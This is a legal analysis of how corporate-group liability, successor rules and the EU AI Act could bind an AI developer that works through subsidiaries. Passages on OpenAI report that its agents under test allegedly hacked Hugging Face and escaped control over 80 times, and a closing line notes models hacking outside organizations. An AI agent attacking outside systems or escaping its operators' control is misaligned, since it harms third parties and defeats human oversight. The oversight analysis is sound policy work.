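In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom had been making clothes for European brands. France responded in 2017 with a law on the *duty of vigilance*. It covers companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide for two consecutive years. Each must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment. The plan must cover the subsidiaries the company controls, wherever they are, and its regular suppliers and subcontractors.

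Anyone with a legal interest, such as a union or campaign group, can send the company a formal notice that its plan falls short. If the company has not fixed the problem after three months, a court can order it to comply and impose a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also sue for damages, but they must prove that a better plan would have prevented their injuries. The original bill also included fines, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify punishment.

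In the first ruling on whether a plan was good enough, a Paris court found in December 2023 that the postal group La Poste had described its risks too generally. It ordered La Poste to draw up a proper risk map, assess its subcontractors against it, consult unions about a system for reporting concerns and publish how it was monitoring its measures. The court refused to impose daily penalties or to dictate specific safeguards, which it considered the company's job to choose. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in June 2025.

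Campaigners sued TotalEnergies in 2019 over its subsidiary's oil project in Uganda, and the parties spent about two years arguing over which court should hear the case. In 2023 a judge dismissed it because the campaigners' demands had changed too much since their original notice and the dispute was too complex for the fast-track procedure they had used.

If Parent were a French company with enough employees, it would have to assess the danger from Subsidiary's model even if it had never intervened in Subsidiary's work. A campaign group could ask a court to order a better assessment before the release, whereas a negligence claim normally requires that someone has already been hurt. But judges who follow the La Poste ruling might order Parent to identify the risk of a cyberattack without ordering it to spend $20 million on testing. The law also focuses on people and the environment, so it is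 poorly suited to an incident that mostly damages property, unless the attack shut down something like a hospital. And an AI company can earn billions of dollars with fewer than 5,000 employees, so the law might not apply to Parent.

### The EU directive after the 2026 amendments

The EU adopted a broader law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It requires large companies to identify, prevent and end certain harms to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains. Lawmakers cut it back before it applied to any company. The amending directive entered into force on March 18, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

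| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From July 26, 2029 |
| EU-wide duty to let victims sue | Yes | No |

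Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the rules into national law, according to the law firm Eubelius, and HSF Kramer's timetable puts the first reporting duties in January 2030. An incident in 2027, the year assumed earlier for the hypothetical group, would happen too early for the rules to apply.

The test for non-EU companies has no minimum number of employees, so it can cover an AI developer with high revenue and a small staff. Parent would be covered if it earned about 28 percent of its $6 billion worldwide turnover in the EU. According to the consultancy Compliance Solutions, the amended directive caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $180 million for Parent. The maximum fine under the AI Act could be the same, but the Commission might be able to collect it only from Subsidiary. Under the directive, Parent would owe the fine because it broke its own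 duty.

Victims lost more from the amendments because the original Article 29(1) required every member state to make companies liable for damage caused by certain breaches of the directive, and now each state can decide for itself. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) urges states to provide for liability anyway and to make sure that victims can effectively pursue their claims in European courts. If only some states do so, victims' rights could depend on which country's law governs their claim. The directive also covers only listed human rights and environmental harms, so Parent could argue, as it could in France, that a cyberattack on businesses falls outside it.

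### How bank regulators supervise whole groups

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed what can happen when no regulator is responsible for a whole corporate group. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the two banks. The group hid huge losses and fictitious loans, and regulators in several countries shut it down in July 1991.

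Bank regulators had already endorsed *consolidated supervision*, in which the parent's home regulator oversees the whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. After BCCI they made it much harder to avoid. In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from major economies, agreed that a capable home regulator should supervise every international banking group, and that a bank needs the consent of both its home and host regulators to open a foreign branch or subsidiary. If the home regulator isn't supervising the group adequately, the host country can restrict the bank's operations or keep it out. The United States made similar supervision a condition for most foreign banks opening American offices.

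Consolidated supervision gives a regulator information about the subsidiary and power over the parent's money. American regulators examine both banks and the companies that control them, and require those companies to be a *source of strength*, meaning they must support a bank subsidiary that gets into trouble. In the invented group, a similar rule could let a regulator inspect Subsidiary's test results and make Parent add $950 million to Subsidiary's capital. Subsidiary would then have the $1 billion it needs for testing to pay for itself under strict liability.

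Giving a regulator authority over a parent company does not ensure that it understands the risks in the subsidiaries. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for supervising the whole AIG insurance group. The agency mostly dealt with savings banks and failed to grasp the danger in a subsidiary that sold a kind of insurance on mortgage investments from offices in London and Connecticut. The subsidiary's losses helped force a rescue in which the US government committed up to $182 billion. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it had authority over Parent but nobody able to judge a cyberattack test.

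Banks also depend on regulators more than AI developers do. A bank can't lawfully take deposits without a license, and it needs access to payment systems. A developer that sells a model to businesses may need access to a particular market, but one that publishes weights needs only an internet connection, so a regulator would have to act before the weights are released.

### The UK's failure-to-prevent offenses

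British prosecutors used to struggle to convict large companies because they usually had to prove that a very senior person was personally guilty. The Bribery Act 2010, in force since July 2011, created an offense that doesn't require this. A company is guilty if an associated person, meaning someone who performs services for it, pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a defense if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offense covers any company that does part of its business in the UK, even if the bribe was paid elsewhere.

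Sweett Group, a British construction consultancy, pleaded guilty after a subsidiary paid bribes to win a hotel contract in Abu Dhabi. In 2016 a court ordered the parent to pay £2.25 million. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported its own bribery, because its safeguards were inadequate. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

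Since September 2025 a similar offense has covered fraud. It applies to organizations that meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Every subsidiary is automatically an associated person, so a parent cannot argue otherwise, as it still could under the bribery law. The fraud must be intended to benefit the organization or its clients and must have some connection to the UK. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

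Neither offense covers carelessness. Parent could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if Subsidiary's staff lied to British customers about safety tests to win business for the group, but not if they skipped the tests and told no lies.

Suppose Parliament created an offense of failing to prevent an AI disaster, and a court would accept nothing less than the $20 million of testing as reasonable procedures. Testing would then eliminate Parent's 3 percent chance of a fine. If Parent considered only the fine, testing would save it money only if the fine exceeded about $667 million, or 11 percent of its revenue. The offense would work much better if the crime were releasing an untested model, whether or not it caused harm. If regulators caught half of such releases, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough.

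A failure-to-prevent offense also gives a parent company less reason to ignore risks. Under a common-law duty of care, the invented Parent could lower its expected liability by disbanding its safety team, but under a failure-to-prevent offense, doing so would destroy its only defense. However, a company may adopt procedures that look good in court but don't prevent much harm. Judges can recognize a missing anti-bribery policy more easily than a poor test for a new AI capability.

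### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a Delaware charity based in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it wanted to turn its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. In October 2025, after obtaining safety commitments, they agreed not to object.

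The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how the whole group develops and releases models. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, a contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's safety actions.

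This gives the parent the power to stop a dangerous project and requires the parent to keep that power. It might have helped in the invented case, because if Parent had had a committee that could consider only safety and had to approve every release, Subsidiary's managers would have had to explain why they skipped the testing.

California's agreement is with the nonprofit, so the state would sue the nonprofit if the business ignored the conditions. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. The memorandum sets no fines. California promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all the important facts, so the state could try to reopen the restructuring if it learned otherwise. But reversing the deal after investors have put in billions of dollars would be so disruptive that OpenAI may doubt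 the state would try. Bonta's more practical remedy is probably a court order requiring the nonprofit to keep a specific promise.

Members of the nonprofit's board must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the business every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, a move out of California or the loss of its sole right to appoint the business's directors. The notice would give the state three weeks to find a legal ground for stopping the change, but no power to veto it. The state can charge the nonprofit for experts to help review the change.

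These rights did not get California everything it wanted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a November lawsuit, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) treats the alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. Unlike the memorandum, the laws behind the suit let the Attorney General seek civil penalties.

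When OpenAI announced its restructuring, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Later evidence is more favorable to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how serious the problems behind these requests were.

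The Hugging Face attack came from models under test, not from a released model. The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests could continue. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about either decision. A parent's right to halt a project does little good if the subsidiary's engineers decide which problems the parent hears about. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

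The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the business still largely overlap. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board and the committee, with only an observer's seat on the business's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. Directors who also answer for the business's success may hesitate to delay its products, though a committee with two outside members is more likely to hear the argument for delay.

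The wording of the mission matters because the directors must put the mission first on safety questions. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits, told Fortune (2026) that neither organization's mission explicitly mentions safety, so it would be hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. A director would still break the rule by approving a risky release to please investors, but might not if they sincerely believed that a fast release would benefit humanity.

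The nonprofit could also give up control. Its powers last as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to keep those shares. According to the Economic Security Project, campaigners asked Bonta this year to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, partly to check whether the nonprofit's governance protects it from conflicts of interest.

Even so, OpenAI is more tightly bound than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it. A trust can choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors, but large enough majorities of shareholders can change the arrangement. Both companies chose their own structures. California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI only because it had started as a charity and needed something from them. If Parent were an ordinary company,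 a state would need another occasion to impose conditions, such as a merger review or a license.

### What happens if the parent's home state does not regulate

The table shows which of these approaches could still cover Parent if it moved its headquarters from California to a country with no AI safety rules and no interest in creating any.

| Approach | Could it still cover Parent? |
|---|---|
| Entity-based AI law | Yes, if another country applied its law to developers that sell there |
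| French vigilance law | No, because it covers only companies based in France |
| EU due diligence directive | Yes, if Parent kept enough sales in the EU |
| Consolidated supervision | Only indirectly, because other countries could refuse entry to an unsupervised group |
| UK failure-to-prevent offense | Yes, if Parent did some business in the UK |
| Conditions like OpenAI's | Only if the state still had authority over Parent or an approval that Parent needed |

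Countries other than the home state can punish a parent more easily than they can supervise it. A British prosecutor can prove after the fact that Parent had no testing procedures, but a foreign inspector who wants to read test results at Parent's offices before a release normally needs permission from the country where the offices are. The home state is therefore most important for oversight that could prevent an irreversible release of weights.

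The home state also has the most to lose if the company leaves. California's memorandum with OpenAI opens with a statement that the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, but only as far as its directors' duties and its mission allow.

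## What happens to a duty when a company merges, moves or transfers its assets

A company may merge into another, move abroad, sell its model or close down before it has fulfilled a safety duty. Twitter merged into X Corp. three weeks after an Australian regulator ordered it to write a report, and the courts had to decide whether X Corp. had to write it.

### The notice to Twitter

On February 22, 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent Twitter, Inc. 31 questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter had confirmed a few days earlier that it was the right legal entity to receive them. It had until March 29 to answer, but on March 15 it merged into X Corp. and ceased to exist. Its lawyer still sent the answers on March 29, as a response from Twitter, Inc.

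The Commissioner found gaps and asked follow-up questions, which X Corp. answered on May 5. In October her office issued X Corp. a penalty notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of 37 days of delay. X Corp. asked the Federal Court to declare that it had never been required to provide the report.

X Corp.'s argument, as the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024) describes it, rested on the wording of the Online Safety Act. The Commissioner may send a notice only to the provider of a service, and a "person" must then comply with it. X Corp. read "person" as the company that had received the notice, and that company no longer existed.

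Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected this reading. A foreign company is a person in Australian law only because another legal system created it, so he could not identify the "person" without looking at foreign law. Under an Australian statute of 1989, questions about a foreign company's *status* depend on the law of the place where it was incorporated.

Twitter was a Delaware company and X Corp. is a Nevada one. The Commissioner argued for Delaware law, under which the surviving company takes on the "restrictions, disabilities and duties" of the one that disappears. X Corp. argued for Nevada law and won the point, because the case was about whether X Corp., not Twitter, had an obligation. Under Nevada's shorter wording, the surviving company has "all of the liabilities" of the other.

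Wheelahan then had to decide whether that rule was part of X Corp.'s status. He relied partly on a 1958 English case about a Greek bank that had replaced another by government decree. The House of Lords held that the new bank owed the old one's debts because the Greek law that created it also made it liable for them. A Nevada merger similarly transfers property, lawsuits and liabilities together, and the old company loses only its *separate* existence.

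The last and hardest question was whether "liabilities" included a duty to answer a regulator's questions, because X Corp. owed the report only if they did. Australian courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, so each side called an American lawyer as a witness. X Corp.'s expert, Bogatz, thought a liability was something a company had to pay. He cited the word's meaning in a Nevada insurance statute and pointed out that casino licenses don't pass automatically in a merger. But he accepted that a court order against the old company would bind the new one, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers only money.

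The Commissioner's expert, Pyle, had handled more than 100 mergers and had never seen anyone argue that only debts survive a merger. If that were the law, he said, companies would merge to escape investigations. Wheelahan preferred his evidence. Nevada's legislature had based its merger law on a national model, so casino regulation was a poor guide to interpreting it. Older Nevada wording had closely resembled Delaware's, and the legislature seemed to have shortened it in 1991 for simplicity, not to let duties disappear.

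On appeal, X Corp.'s barrister, Bret Walker, argued that the duty could not continue because Twitter had ceased to exist, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. Three appeal judges rejected every ground in July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*.

X Corp. then admitted that it had left five parts of the questionnaire blank and answered others incompletely. In May 2026 the court approved an agreed penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, and a contribution of A$100,000 to the Commissioner's costs (Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026)). X Corp. could have paid the A$610,500 in 2023. Fighting the notice delayed the penalty by more than two years and cost it a modest A$139,500 more, plus its own legal fees.

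### If Nevada's merger law had been narrower

If Nevada's statute had passed on only debts, nobody would have owed the report, because Twitter was gone and X Corp. had never received a notice. The Commissioner could have sent X Corp. a new notice, since it was now the provider, and given it at least 28 days to reply. Most of the questions concerned current practices, so she would have lost little information, but she would have lost the penalty.

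The gap would matter more for a duty with a short deadline, such as New York's requirement to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If a developer merged on the second day and the duty lapsed, the state might not learn of the incident until somebody asked.

Under the ruling, an Australian safety duty also depends on how a Nevada court would probably read a Nevada statute. A state or country that wanted to attract companies could pass a narrower merger law, and the Australian rule would lead judges to apply it. Wheelahan noted that the Online Safety Act could have included its own way of identifying the company, but did not. A sentence requiring whoever takes over a service to answer notices given to its predecessor would fix this, and lawmakers could add a similar sentence to an AI statute.

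### Economic successors in Europe

EU competition law makes the undertaking liable rather than one particular company, so liability can be determined without consulting the law of the place of incorporation. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019) shows how this applies when the original company no longer exists.

Finnish asphalt companies ran a cartel from 1994 to 2002. Skanska and two other companies bought cartel members, liquidated them and carried on their businesses. The city of Vantaa, which had overpaid for asphalt, sued the buyers in 2009. Under Finnish law, only the company that caused the damage had to pay, unless someone had used the corporate structure artificially to avoid liability. An appeal court therefore rejected the city's claims over the liquidated companies.

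The EU court held that the buyers could be liable because competition law would lose its force if companies could escape by "simply changing their identity." Vantaa did not have to prove that the buyers had meant to avoid paying, or had known about the cartel. Until then, courts had used this test only for fines, according to Krogerus' *ECJ confirms that economic successors can be held liable for competition damages* (2019).

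This can be hard on an honest buyer, who may be liable for a secret cartel that ended before the purchase. The usual reply is that a buyer can investigate first and insist on a lower price or a guarantee from the seller, whereas a customer of the cartel can do neither. Under the test, a seller that survives as a working company normally remains liable instead of the buyer, except in some transfers between companies under common control.

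If an AI law used the same test, a sister company that took over Subsidiary's model and customers would also take over its liability, wherever either company was incorporated. But if the group published the model's weights and then closed Subsidiary, there might be no business for another company to continue.

### James Hardie's foundation

Twitter's merger doesn't seem to have been an attempt to escape the notice. James Hardie, by contrast, set out to separate itself from its asbestos claims. The building products group was once Australia's largest maker of asbestos products, and people with asbestos diseases were suing two of its subsidiaries. A company paper in the NSW Government's *Annexure K* (2023) warned that the subsidiaries' liabilities could exceed their net worth, noted that the parent had no obligation to cover a shortfall, and recommended handing the two companies to a foundation.

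The group did so in February 2001, with A$293 million to pay all future claims, according to the law firm Turner Freeman. *Report of the Special Commission of Inquiry* (Jackson, 2004) examined a financial model behind the plan. The model assumed earnings of 11.7 percent a year for 51 years, which would turn one dollar into about $280, compared with about $32 at 7 percent.

Later in 2001 the group made a new Dutch company its parent. A judge in New South Wales had to approve the change, and the old Australian parent kept a right to call on the Dutch company for up to A$1.9 billion. In 2003 the group canceled that right without any payment. Jackson's inquiry concluded in 2004 that the foundation would run out of money within about three years.

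The parent had a strong legal position, for the same reasons that protect Parent in the invented case, but it gave in to political pressure when unions threatened boycotts and the state government threatened legislation. In December 2004 it promised roughly another £568 million, or $1.1 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2004). The state passed laws to support the deal, and shareholders approved the final agreement in February 2007, six years after the foundation began. The foundation kept paying claims in the meantime, so the delay mainly threatened people who had not yet fallen ill.

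By May 2024 the group had paid more than A$2.2 billion, mostly to compensate victims, according to James Hardie's *Asbestos Fact Sheet*. That is over seven times what it originally left behind. The group moved again in 2010, to Ireland, and kept paying because the agreement binds it until at least 2045 wherever it is based. In 2012 Australia's High Court upheld findings that directors had broken their duties by approving a misleading announcement that the foundation had enough money.

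Asbestos victims had unions, a sympathetic government and a company that still sold building products in Australia. People injured by an AI model might be scattered across many countries, and its developer might not be vulnerable to a boycott.

### Johnson & Johnson's Texas two-step

A Texas company can divide itself in two and decide which half gets which assets and debts. In a *Texas two-step*, the half with the debts then files for bankruptcy, which pauses lawsuits against it. The other half keeps the business and stays out of bankruptcy.

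In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson split the subsidiary that had sold its baby powder into one company that took the business and another, LTL Management, that took the talc claims. About 38,000 people were claiming that talc in the company's products had given them cancer, which Johnson & Johnson denies. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days after the split. Johnson & Johnson and the company that took the business had promised LTL they would fund the claims up to the old subsidiary's value, about $61.5 billion.

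In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of the bankruptcy because the promised money meant the company was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, hours after the formal dismissal, with a weaker guarantee and an offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case too. A third attempt, through another new company in Texas, failed in March 2025 because the judge found serious flaws in the claimants' vote and thought the plan shielded too many other companies from lawsuits.

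The attempts lasted three and a half years and stopped most talc trials for well over a year. Claimants received nothing under any of the three plans, although Johnson & Johnson settled some cases separately. Claimants who had not settled went back to suing individually.

If a parent that tries this backs the new company generously, a court may find no reason for a bankruptcy and dismiss the case. If it doesn't, creditors can argue that it stripped the company of assets to cheat them. Bankruptcy judges in North Carolina apply a test that makes dismissal much harder. The paper company Georgia-Pacific created Bestwall in the same way for its asbestos claims, and Bestwall filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy in 2025. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have let judges presume bad faith in such cases, but it lapsed.

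A parent that trained a model itself can use the two-step. If Parent had trained the model, it could wait for the incident, split in two and assign the $2 billion claim to the weaker company. With $6 billion in yearly revenue, Parent might well lose in court eventually, but victims who need money quickly may settle for less than they are owed before then.

### Selling a model

Under New York's original rule, in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer that transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model also transferred its duties to the buyer. The buyer became the "large developer" even if it had never trained a model.

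This makes sense for an honest sale. The buyer controls the model, can repair it and will probably hear about incidents first. But the rule also let a seller escape its duties. Subsidiary could have sold the model to a company with no assets, which would have owed the duties from then on. A seller that kept one minor right, such as a license to use the model internally, would have remained the developer, and the buyer running the model would have owed nothing.

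The rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act omits the rule, and its duties stay with whoever trained the model.

The subsidiary would therefore remain a frontier developer after selling the model, because it can't undo the training. The buyer would probably become one only if it did enough further training to cross the computing threshold itself. The seller couldn't escape the duty by selling, but it would no longer control the model. It might not even have to report an incident, because the act covers incidents involving a developer's own models ("its frontier models") and the seller could argue that the model now belongs to the buyer.

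The amended act mentions transfers once, when it requires a developer to renew its ownership disclosure after a model changes hands. This should at least alert the state to the sale. In the New York State Senate's text, the daily fine for a missing disclosure applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York. The state could try to fine a buyer under this provision, but the act doesn't define "large frontier model" and requires disclosure only from large frontier developers.

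A merger would work differently from a sale. If Subsidiary merged into a sister company, the sister would normally inherit its liabilities, and there is a good argument from *X Corp* that these include regulatory duties. But X Corp. was running the social network itself by then, so the Online Safety Act applied to it directly, and the dispute was only about an old notice. The sister company would have trained no models, so all its duties would have to come through the merger, including any duty to report an incident that happened afterward. New York and California could remove the doubt by adding "or its successor" to the definition of a frontier developer.

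Rules about successors are hardest to apply when a model is copied. Subsidiary can give Parent a copy of the weights and keep its own, so neither company has replaced the other. If Subsidiary publishes the weights, thousands of people may hold copies, but nobody has acquired the full rights that the first RAISE Act required. The state laws still treat Subsidiary as the developer, even though it can no longer control the model.

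### What victims can recover after a sale

In the United States, a company that buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the sale was a merger in all but name, if the buyer is the old company continuing under a new name, or if the purpose was fraud. California added another exception in *Ray v. Alad* (1977), where a company bought a ladder maker's business, kept its name and went on making the same ladders, while the original company dissolved. The state's Supreme Court let a man who had fallen from one of the original company's ladders sue the buyer. New York's highest court has declined to adopt this rule, so people harmed by the same AI model could have different rights in the two states.

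Creditors can also challenge the price of a transfer. Suppose Subsidiary gave the model's commercial rights to Parent for nothing and was left with too little to cover the risks of its business. Under a law that most states have adopted, victims, including people injured after the transfer, could recover the value of those rights from Parent, generally if they sued within four years. The law is less useful if Subsidiary published the weights, because there is no single recipient to sue.

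### Closing Subsidiary

Subsidiary could instead wind itself up after the release and return its $50 million to Parent. If it were a California company, victims could recover that money from Parent for up to four years after the dissolution. But Subsidiary is offshore, so that rule would not apply. In *Greb v. Diamond International* (2013), a man sued a dissolved Delaware company in California over asbestos more than three years after it had closed. The California Supreme Court applied Delaware's three-year limit and held that he had sued too late.

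As in *X Corp*, the law of the place of incorporation decided what was left of the company. If the hypothetical incident happened after the offshore time limit had expired, the victims would recover nothing from Subsidiary. If Subsidiary expected to close in time to avoid liability, it would also lose its small incentive to test the model. Victims could still sue Parent for its own carelessness.

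Closing Subsidiary would also leave nobody required to report the incident, unless Parent counted as a developer too. American nuclear operators must set aside money to dismantle a reactor before they start running it. California and New York don't require AI developers to set aside money for models that may outlast the company, or to name another company that will take over their duties.

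## Laws that apply wherever the developer is based

A developer has to follow the product rules of the countries where it sells, wherever it is incorporated. A Japanese carmaker, for example, has to meet European crash standards to sell cars in Europe, whoever owns it and wherever it builds them. Several AI laws work the same way. They are hard to apply to models that a developer uses only inside the company, to weights that anyone can download, and to developers that stay out of the regulated market.

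### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A model is placed on the market when someone first supplies it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if they supply it for free.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these words. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that uploads weights to a public repository for download in the EU has placed the model on the market, and the developer is the provider, not the website that hosts the file.

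In the invented group, Subsidiary would therefore become a provider by posting the model file, even if it had no office, staff or customers in Europe. It could argue that giving a model away isn't a commercial activity. That argument might work for a university, but Subsidiary belongs to a company with $6 billion in revenue, and the free model might bring customers to Parent.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Subsidiary's model took 30 times that. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. But a developer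 that doesn't plan to sell in Europe can argue that it isn't a provider yet, so the Commission may learn about its model only after release.

The guidelines also confirm that a company that commissions a model and releases it itself is the provider, but they have no example like Parent's case, in which a subsidiary develops a model with its parent's staff and money and also releases it. In the closest example, several organizations develop a model for a consortium. The provider is then usually the consortium's coordinator, although the Commission decides case by case.

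Parent coordinated the project in practice, so the Commission could use this example against it. Parent would answer that a consortium is a partnership of independent organizations, and that only Subsidiary's name was on the release.

### The representative in Europe

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk, so Subsidiary would need one.

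Requiring developers to appoint a representative gives officials someone to contact, and a representative with a reputation to protect may turn away a careless client. The AI Office now expects providers to have appointed one, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers. The duty is a small burden for a developer that intends to comply, but a developer that ignores the rest of the AI Act has little reason to hire someone who must report it.

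### Importing only the results

A company might also keep an AI system abroad and import only its output. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system. The contractor processes data from the EU and sends back the results, but nobody sells or uses the system in Europe. To prevent companies from avoiding the law this way, the Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is intended for use in the EU.

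Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies where an AI system's output is used in the EU, while Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there, as *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out. Read literally, Article 2 could cover a Brazilian firm whose customer forwarded an AI-generated report to Paris without telling it. A court might use the recital to interpret the article more narrowly, but a recital can't override the text of a law.

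In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways to comply with the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose, a practice they call *avoision*. A foreign firm could have its staff read an AI system's output and send only their own decision to Europe, then argue that Europeans were relying on a person. It could also pass the output through ordinary software first. Or a developer could train its models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training there.

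These are mostly predictions, because Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, and relied on examples from other fields. Some seed producers, for instance, responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering seeds with radiation and chemicals, methods the rules did not cover. Yew and colleagues accept that courts may reject some of the tactics, and recommend that lawmakers state explicitly that adding a human or a simple program at the end of a system doesn't take it outside the Act.

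The rule on outputs would do little for the victims in the invented case because it applies to AI systems, such as a finished hiring tool, and not to the general-purpose models inside them. If someone outside Europe used Subsidiary's model to attack a French company, the rule would not have required Subsidiary to test the model.

### When the developer excludes Europe

Suppose Subsidiary licenses its model to a software company in Singapore, which builds it into an accounting assistant and sells the assistant in France. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the assistant does, and Subsidiary is the model's provider even though it never dealt with anyone in Europe. Subsidiary can avoid this by ruling out the model's use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way," including in products that other companies intend to sell there. If the Singapore company still sells the assistant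 in France, it becomes the model's provider.

Somebody therefore owes the duties for any general-purpose model inside a product on the European market. But the Singapore company did not train this model. It can test the model and add filters, but it may know little about the training data and may be unable to afford the work. If it obeys the law, it will probably stop selling in France. The exclusion also lets Subsidiary hand its duties to a customer by adding a sentence to a contract.

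The exclusion would work less well if Subsidiary's sister company sold the assistant in France. The Commission could argue that a group hasn't unequivocally excluded a market in which it sells the model. If the exclusion still held, the sister company would be the provider, and it would probably have customers and money in Europe.

Whether EU law applies is harder to determine when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer might post them on a site that anyone can reach, under a license that forbids their use in Europe. The Commission would argue that the file was available for download in the EU, while the developer would argue that it had excluded the EU as clearly as the guidelines require. The guidelines don't settle this. Also blocking European internet addresses would strengthen the developer's case, though a determined European could still get a copy.

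Meta used a license of this kind in 2024 for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images. It gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it made an exception for end users of products containing the models, so other companies could still sell such products in Europe. Under the guidelines, published in 2025, that exception would probably have made the exclusion too weak.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too, but only if the modification is significant. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Subsidiary's model, a third is 10^26 operations, which very few companies could afford. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Stripping the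 safeguards from a published model takes far less computing than either threshold.

### The AI Office's first four months

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, inspect their models and order models off the market. By then, officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked outside organizations, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions and use its powers if those fail.

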